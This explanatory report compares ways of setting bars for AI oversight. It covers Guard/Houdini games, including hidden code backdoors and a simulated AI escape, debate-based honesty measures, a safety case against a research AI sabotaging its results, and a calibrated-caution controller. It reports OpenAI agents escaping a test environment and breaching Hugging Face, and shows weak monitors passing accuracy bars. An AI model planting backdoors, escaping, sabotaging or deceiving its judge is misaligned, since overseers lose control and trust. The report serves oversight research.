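When no stronger judge exists to check a developer's most capable model, the developer can't measure a ceiling and so can't calculate a PGR, but it can still set a fixed bar. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) cites fixed American risk limits from other industries, including one in 100,000 per hour for the fatality rate of aircraft and one in 10,000 per year for damage to a nuclear reactor's core. The paper takes a first step towards similar figures for AI oversight.

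### Success rates in four games

Engels and colleagues model oversight as a game between a "Guard", the overseer, and a "Houdini", a usually stronger model that tries to get past it. Language models played both roles in four games:

- In Mafia, five villagers (the Guards) try to find the one Mafia member (the Houdini) by discussion and voting.
- In Debate, the two debaters are the Houdinis and the judge is the Guard.
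- In Backdoor Code, the Houdini hides a malicious behaviour in a working program, and the Guard inspects the code.
- In Wargames, the Houdini plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company, and the Guard plays the company's monitor. Another model narrates the story and decides whether the AI escaped.

They rated the players with Elo scores, a system from chess that turns a difference in rating into a chance of winning:

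Guard's chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^((Houdini's Elo − Guard's Elo) / 400))

A player rated 400 points below its opponent should win one game in 11, or 9.1% (own arithmetic). Engels and colleagues took each model's general Elo from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. They also gave each model separate ratings as Guard and as Houdini, and fitted lines relating these to its general Elo. A 400-point gap in general Elo can therefore correspond to a larger or smaller gap in a particular game.

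The published success rates also allow for oversight in several steps. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Every step has to succeed, so the overall success rate is the product of the rates for each step. Engels and colleagues used whichever number of steps gave the highest overall success rate.

| Game | Success at a general gap of 400 | A Guard acting at random |
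|---|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% | 50% in a single debate |
| Mafia | 13.5% | almost never wins |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% | almost never wins |
| Wargames | 9.4% | almost never wins |

The highest of the four rates is barely better than an even chance. Debate has the highest rate only because its judge chooses between two answers. It has the smallest gain over random play, at 1.7 points compared with roughly 9 to 13 for the others (own arithmetic).

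These rates are projections. The models in the study had general ratings from 1103 to 1377, so the widest gap tested was 274 points (own arithmetic). Engels and colleagues assumed that the fitted lines continue beyond that range without levelling off.

A Guard can also win without doing anything useful. In Backdoor Code, Houdinis often failed to produce a working backdoor, which counted as a win for the Guard. A Guard that approved every program would have won those games too. More capable Houdinis won more often because more of their backdoors worked. The Guard was no more likely to miss a working backdoor from a stronger model.

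The required success rate depends on how many times oversight has to succeed. Engels and colleagues give a formula for the case where any single failure means permanent loss of control:

chance of keeping control = (success rate)^(number of occasions)

At a success rate of 51.7% per attempt, the chance of succeeding twice in a row is 27%. A 90% chance of succeeding 100 times in a row would require a success rate of about 99.9% per attempt (own arithmetic). Even a bar of 90% per attempt would leave almost no chance of 100 successes in a row.

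### Whether honesty pays better than deception

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues propose a measure that needs neither an unaided overseer nor a ceiling. Their agent score difference, or ASD, compares what an AI earns from the judge by arguing for the true answer with what it earns by arguing for the false one:

ASD = log *p*(true) − log *p*(false)

Here *p*(true) is the probability that the judge gives the true answer after the AI argues for it, and *p*(false) is the probability that the judge gives the false answer after the AI argues for that one. The two come from separate runs, so they need not add up to 1. If a judge believes an honest AI with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the ASD is 0.29. The fixed reference is zero, and any value above it means that the AI scores higher when it is honest.

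ASD does not depend on how often the AI is honest. In the comparison of advisers, the invented judge's 80% and 60% figures stayed the same. The judge was right 60% of the time with one adviser and 76% with another, but the ASD would be 0.29 with either. A judge who believes everything gives both answers a probability of 1, so the ASD is zero (own arithmetic) and OpenTrust fails this test however accurate the AI is.

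Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried the measure on 100 school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and several stronger models as the arguing AI. They used a version based on squared errors because logarithms can become infinite. That version simplifies to 2 × (*p*(true) − *p*(false)), so it ranges from −2 to 2, and half its value is the honest AI's advantage in probability (own derivation).

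| Method | ASD | Honest AI's advantage (own arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, four versions | 1.37 to 1.42 | 0.68 to 0.71 |
| Judge alone | 1.24 | 0.62 |
| One argument for one answer, with no questions | 1.23 | 0.61 |
| Consultancy, four versions | 0.28 to 0.37 | 0.14 to 0.18 |

Every method scores above zero, even consultancy, which gives honesty a much smaller advantage than it has when the judge decides without hearing the AI. The unaided judge does well because it can already solve many of the problems, so an AI that argued for the answer the judge already believed would usually be arguing for the true one. Debate adds only 0.07 to 0.09 to the unaided judge's score. Readers still have to compare a method with the unaided judge to learn whether it helps.

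Whether a small positive value is enough depends on how strongly the AI responds to incentives. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues model this with a parameter β:

probability that the AI argues for the truth = 1 / (1 + e^(−ASD/β))

As β approaches zero, any positive ASD makes the AI honest every time. At β = 1, the value they used, an ASD of 1.4 makes it honest 80% of the time and an ASD of 0.33 only 58% of the time, by my calculation.

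An average ASD above zero can include questions on which an AI does better by lying. In a hypothetical set of 100 questions, if the ASD were 0.6 on 90 and −0.4 on the other ten, the average would be 0.5, but an AI that could recognise those ten would have reason to lie on them. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues share this concern and recommend that future work look at the worst cases as well as the average.

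### What a safety case requires of the judge

The harm that errors would cause should determine how high a bar is. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, start from a specific use. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Theirs concerns an AI that does research inside an AI company, in a data centre with no outside connection, and might sabotage its results. The company trains it through debate and has to defend four claims:

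1. Training has brought the debaters close to the best possible play.
2. When they play that well, the model makes mistakes in at most a fraction ε′ of cases.
3. Continued training during use keeps the error rate below a slightly higher fraction, ε.
4. The model cannot cause unacceptable harm at an error rate of ε.

Both error limits apply to the trained model. For the judge, the developer must bound the *systematic* error, because random errors should average out over training. Since an AI simulates the human judges, the developer would have to show that this error is low enough both between the people's judgments and reality and between the simulation and the people's judgments. Buhl and colleagues give no figure for either, and name the question of what level is "low enough" as an unsolved difficulty.

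An accuracy bar does not distinguish between random and systematic errors. Suppose one judge errs at random on 20% of verdicts. On any question, a true answer still earns a reward four times as often as a false one, so training favours the truth. Another judge errs on only 2% of verdicts but always accepts one kind of false claim, and a model could learn to make that kind of claim. A 90% bar would reject the judge who is safer to train with and accept the other. (The numbers are invented.)

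Repeated checking has the same weakness. Buhl and colleagues would put each finished research paper through several debates and use it only if it passed them all. If a flawed paper had an independent 20% chance of passing each debate, it would pass all five of five debates about 0.03% of the time (own arithmetic). But if the judge always missed the paper's flaw, five debates would be no better than one.

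The right value of ε depends on how many bad actions the setting can tolerate. Buhl and colleagues cautiously treat every error as if the model had chosen it to do the most harm possible. In an invented example, if 50 coordinated bad actions were enough for a disaster and the AI took 10,000 actions before each reset, an error rate of 1% would allow about 100 bad actions, twice the number needed. The same rate might be acceptable for an AI that took only 100 actions before each reset.

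Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone can make a strong argument of this kind yet. A developer would also need evidence that the model had not avoided strategies that would earn high reward during training to keep them from being reinforced, and that debaters could not win with false arguments whose flaw neither side could find.

### An error rate held down by a controller

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) presents a method that lets the user choose an error rate and then adjusts the system's caution to keep to it.

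At each step, a strong agent proposes several actions and gives each one a score for usefulness. Weaker overseers score the same actions. One action is always a cautious fallback, such as doing nothing. The penalty for an action is the total amount by which the overseers' scores for it differ from their scores for the fallback. The system takes the action with the highest value of

usefulness − λ × penalty

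where λ sets how cautious the system is. Afterwards it observes the loss, which is 1 if the action was harmful and 0 if not (intermediate values are also possible), and adjusts λ towards the chosen error rate α:

new λ = λ + η × (loss − α)

The constant η sets the size of the adjustment. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.3, a harmful action raises λ by 0.285 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015, so it takes 19 harmless actions to reverse the increase from one harmful action (own arithmetic).

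The guarantee follows from adding up the adjustments. After *T* actions,

average loss = α + (final λ − starting λ) / (η × *T*)

λ cannot grow without limit, because above some level, λ*, the system always takes the fallback. The fallback causes no loss, so λ then comes down again. The average loss is therefore at most

α + [(λ* − starting λ) / η + 1] / *T*

and the second term shrinks towards zero as *T* grows. The result holds even if an adversary chooses the situations. It can take a while to become useful, though. If λ* were 3 and λ started at 0, then with the settings above the guaranteed limit after 300 actions would be 8.7%, well above the 5% target (own arithmetic, with an invented λ*).

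The proof requires a harmless fallback in every situation, overseers whose scores always distinguish the fallback at least slightly from other actions, and an accurate observation of the loss after every action. The overseers need not be good at recognising harmful actions, but if they are bad at it, the system meets its target by using the fallback more often and gets less done.

Overman and Bayati's main experiment shows that meeting an accuracy bar can reveal little about the overseers. An agent wrote three patches for each of 300 real software problems. The most thorough patch had a 50% chance of containing a deliberate vulnerability, while the quickest, which served as the fallback, never had one. Ten overseers, all smaller models, scored each patch after seeing four random files from the project.

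For comparison, the last column gives the expected result of a method without overseers, which uses the thorough patch on a random share of problems and the fallback on the rest. The share is chosen so that the same number of vulnerable patches get through.

| Target | Vulnerable patches used | Problems solved | Solved by random mixing (own arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback only | 0% | 12.0% | 12.0% |
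| 1% | 1.3% | 13.0% | 12.4% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% | 13.5% |
| 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% | 15.0% |
| 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% | 18.5% |
| No oversight | 55.0% | 29.0% | 29.0% |

The system stayed close to its targets, as the theory predicts. But in these rows it solved only about one to four more problems out of 300 with the overseers than with random mixing, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Someone who checked only the error rate would call the oversight a success at every target.

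The overseers may have contributed more in a text-based adventure game, where the loss was the number of avoidable ethical violations. With a 15% target, the agent had a violation rate of 12.7% and earned a reward of 55.5, compared with about 46 for random mixing at the same violation rate (own arithmetic). At the 5% target, however, random mixing would have done about as well as the overseers.

A limit on the average also permits individual disasters. At the 5% target, 15 vulnerable patches went into use, and one might be enough for an attacker. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that their method is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes and that reliable observations of harm are often scarce. Their guarantee holds when observations are delayed or randomly noisy, but not when they consistently miss some of the harm. If later inspection found only half of the vulnerabilities, the system would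 settle at a recorded rate of 5% and a real rate of 10% (own arithmetic).

### Do developers publish a bar?

No published developer document seems to set a minimum accuracy for overseers. The nearest candidate is OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), which argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

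Press accounts of OpenAI's guidelines describe requirements without accuracy figures. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* says OpenAI recommends live monitoring with high recall, meaning it should catch a large share of misaligned actions. The guidelines also call for "blocking thresholds", but these concern models that recognise when someone is testing them. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that several senior managers should review each safety case and any of them should be able to veto the training run.

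OpenAI's published numbers are mostly about speed. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports a goal of issuing an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that an alert about a likely serious security violation is false.

OpenAI also replayed the records of the July attack on Hugging Face, in which its agents had escaped from a test environment. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the new monitoring raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face's systems. This is encouraging, but OpenAI had expanded the monitoring after that same incident. A replay of one known incident also can't give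 an error rate, since a monitor that raised an alert about everything would have been just as fast.

There is a reasonable argument against holding all overseers to a single accuracy bar. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes several layers of protection and says the company evaluates whether they are "sufficient" in combination. In a made-up example, if a monitor misses 20% of dangerous actions, a sandbox lets through 1%, and the two fail independently, 0.2% would get past both. A less accurate monitor may therefore be acceptable behind a stronger sandbox. But outsiders can't check a judgment of "sufficient" without knowing how often each layer fails.

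### How approving everything can pass

Suppose an overseer has to check 1,000 outputs, 50 of which are wrong, and the bar is 95% accuracy. This example is invented, and its results are this report's own calculations.

| | Approve everything | Inspect the outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs caught | 0 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| Good outputs rejected | 0 of 950 | 60 of 950 |
| Accuracy | 95% | 93% |
| Share of approved outputs that are wrong | 5.0% | 1.1% |

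An overseer who approves everything passes the accuracy bar, while one who inspects the outputs and catches four fifths of the errors fails it. Measuring uplift over approving everything would not correct this, because the inspecting overseer would score −2 points. Macro-F1, which gives equal weight to the verdicts on right and wrong outputs, ranks the two sensibly, with 0.49 for approving everything and 0.75 for inspection.

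Accuracy treats a missed error and a needless rejection as equally bad. Inspection prevents 40 missed errors but causes 60 needless rejections, so it is better whenever a missed error does more than one and a half times as much harm as a needless rejection. For a vulnerability in important software, the ratio is surely far higher. A developer could set separate bars for the share of wrong outputs caught and the share of good outputs rejected, so that neither approving everything nor rejecting everything would pass both.

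The choice of test questions can also determine which approaches pass. If the bar is raised to 96%, both approaches fail. Adding 1,000 outputs so plainly right that any overseer would approve them brings the score for approving everything to 97.5% and the score for inspection to 96.5%. Both then pass, though neither has become better at finding errors.

The same easy questions halve the difference between the two approaches, from −2 points to −1, but leave PGR at −0.4 because the gap to a perfect score also halves. PGR has this advantage only on questions counted as correct in the floor, the result and the ceiling. A fixed bar is meaningful only for a test whose mix of easy and hard cases resembles the overseer's real work.

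### All three measures need known answers

Even a fixed bar requires someone to know which verdicts were right. ASD requires this too, since the experimenter must tell the AI which answer to defend. Overman and Bayati's controller also requires it, because it needs feedback after each action on whether that action did harm.

Testing an overseer against a strict accuracy bar requires many cases with known answers. To show with 95% confidence that an overseer errs less than once in 1,000 verdicts, an experimenter would need it to judge about 3,000 representative cases without a mistake (own arithmetic). Collecting that many cases may be feasible for school mathematics, but hardly for judgments on whether a long research project contains sabotage.

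Errors in the answer key affect the three measures differently. Suppose that verdicts are yes or no, that an overseer is right 80% of the time alone and 90% with help, and that the ceiling is 100%. If 5% of the answers in the key are wrong at random, the measured accuracies become 77%, 86% and 95%. Uplift falls from 10 points to 9, and PGR stays at 0.5. The assisted overseer now fails a 90% bar that it would otherwise have passed, and even a perfect overseer would fail a 96% bar (own arithmetic).

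Errors are worse when the overseer shares them with the people who supplied the answers. If both believe the same plausible falsehood, the experiment counts the overseer's mistake as correct. All three measures can then look good on cases where oversight has failed.

Researchers can create known answers by planting errors, as Overman and Bayati did with vulnerabilities. But planted errors may be easier to find than real ones. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that the backdoors in their game were often obvious to people, and that real attacks can span many files.

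Buhl and colleagues try to avoid needing known answers for the model's outputs by comparing debate with an imaginary process that follows every possible argument and counter-argument to its end, with a judge ruling on each branch. If debate provably gave nearly the same results, and the full process usually reached the truth, the model's answers would usually be true. Nobody could run the full process in practice, so the evidence that it is reliable has to come from theory and from tests of the judges. Those tests are easiest in fields such as mathematics, where people can check the answers, and Buhl and colleagues warn that the results may not carry over to fields where people can't.
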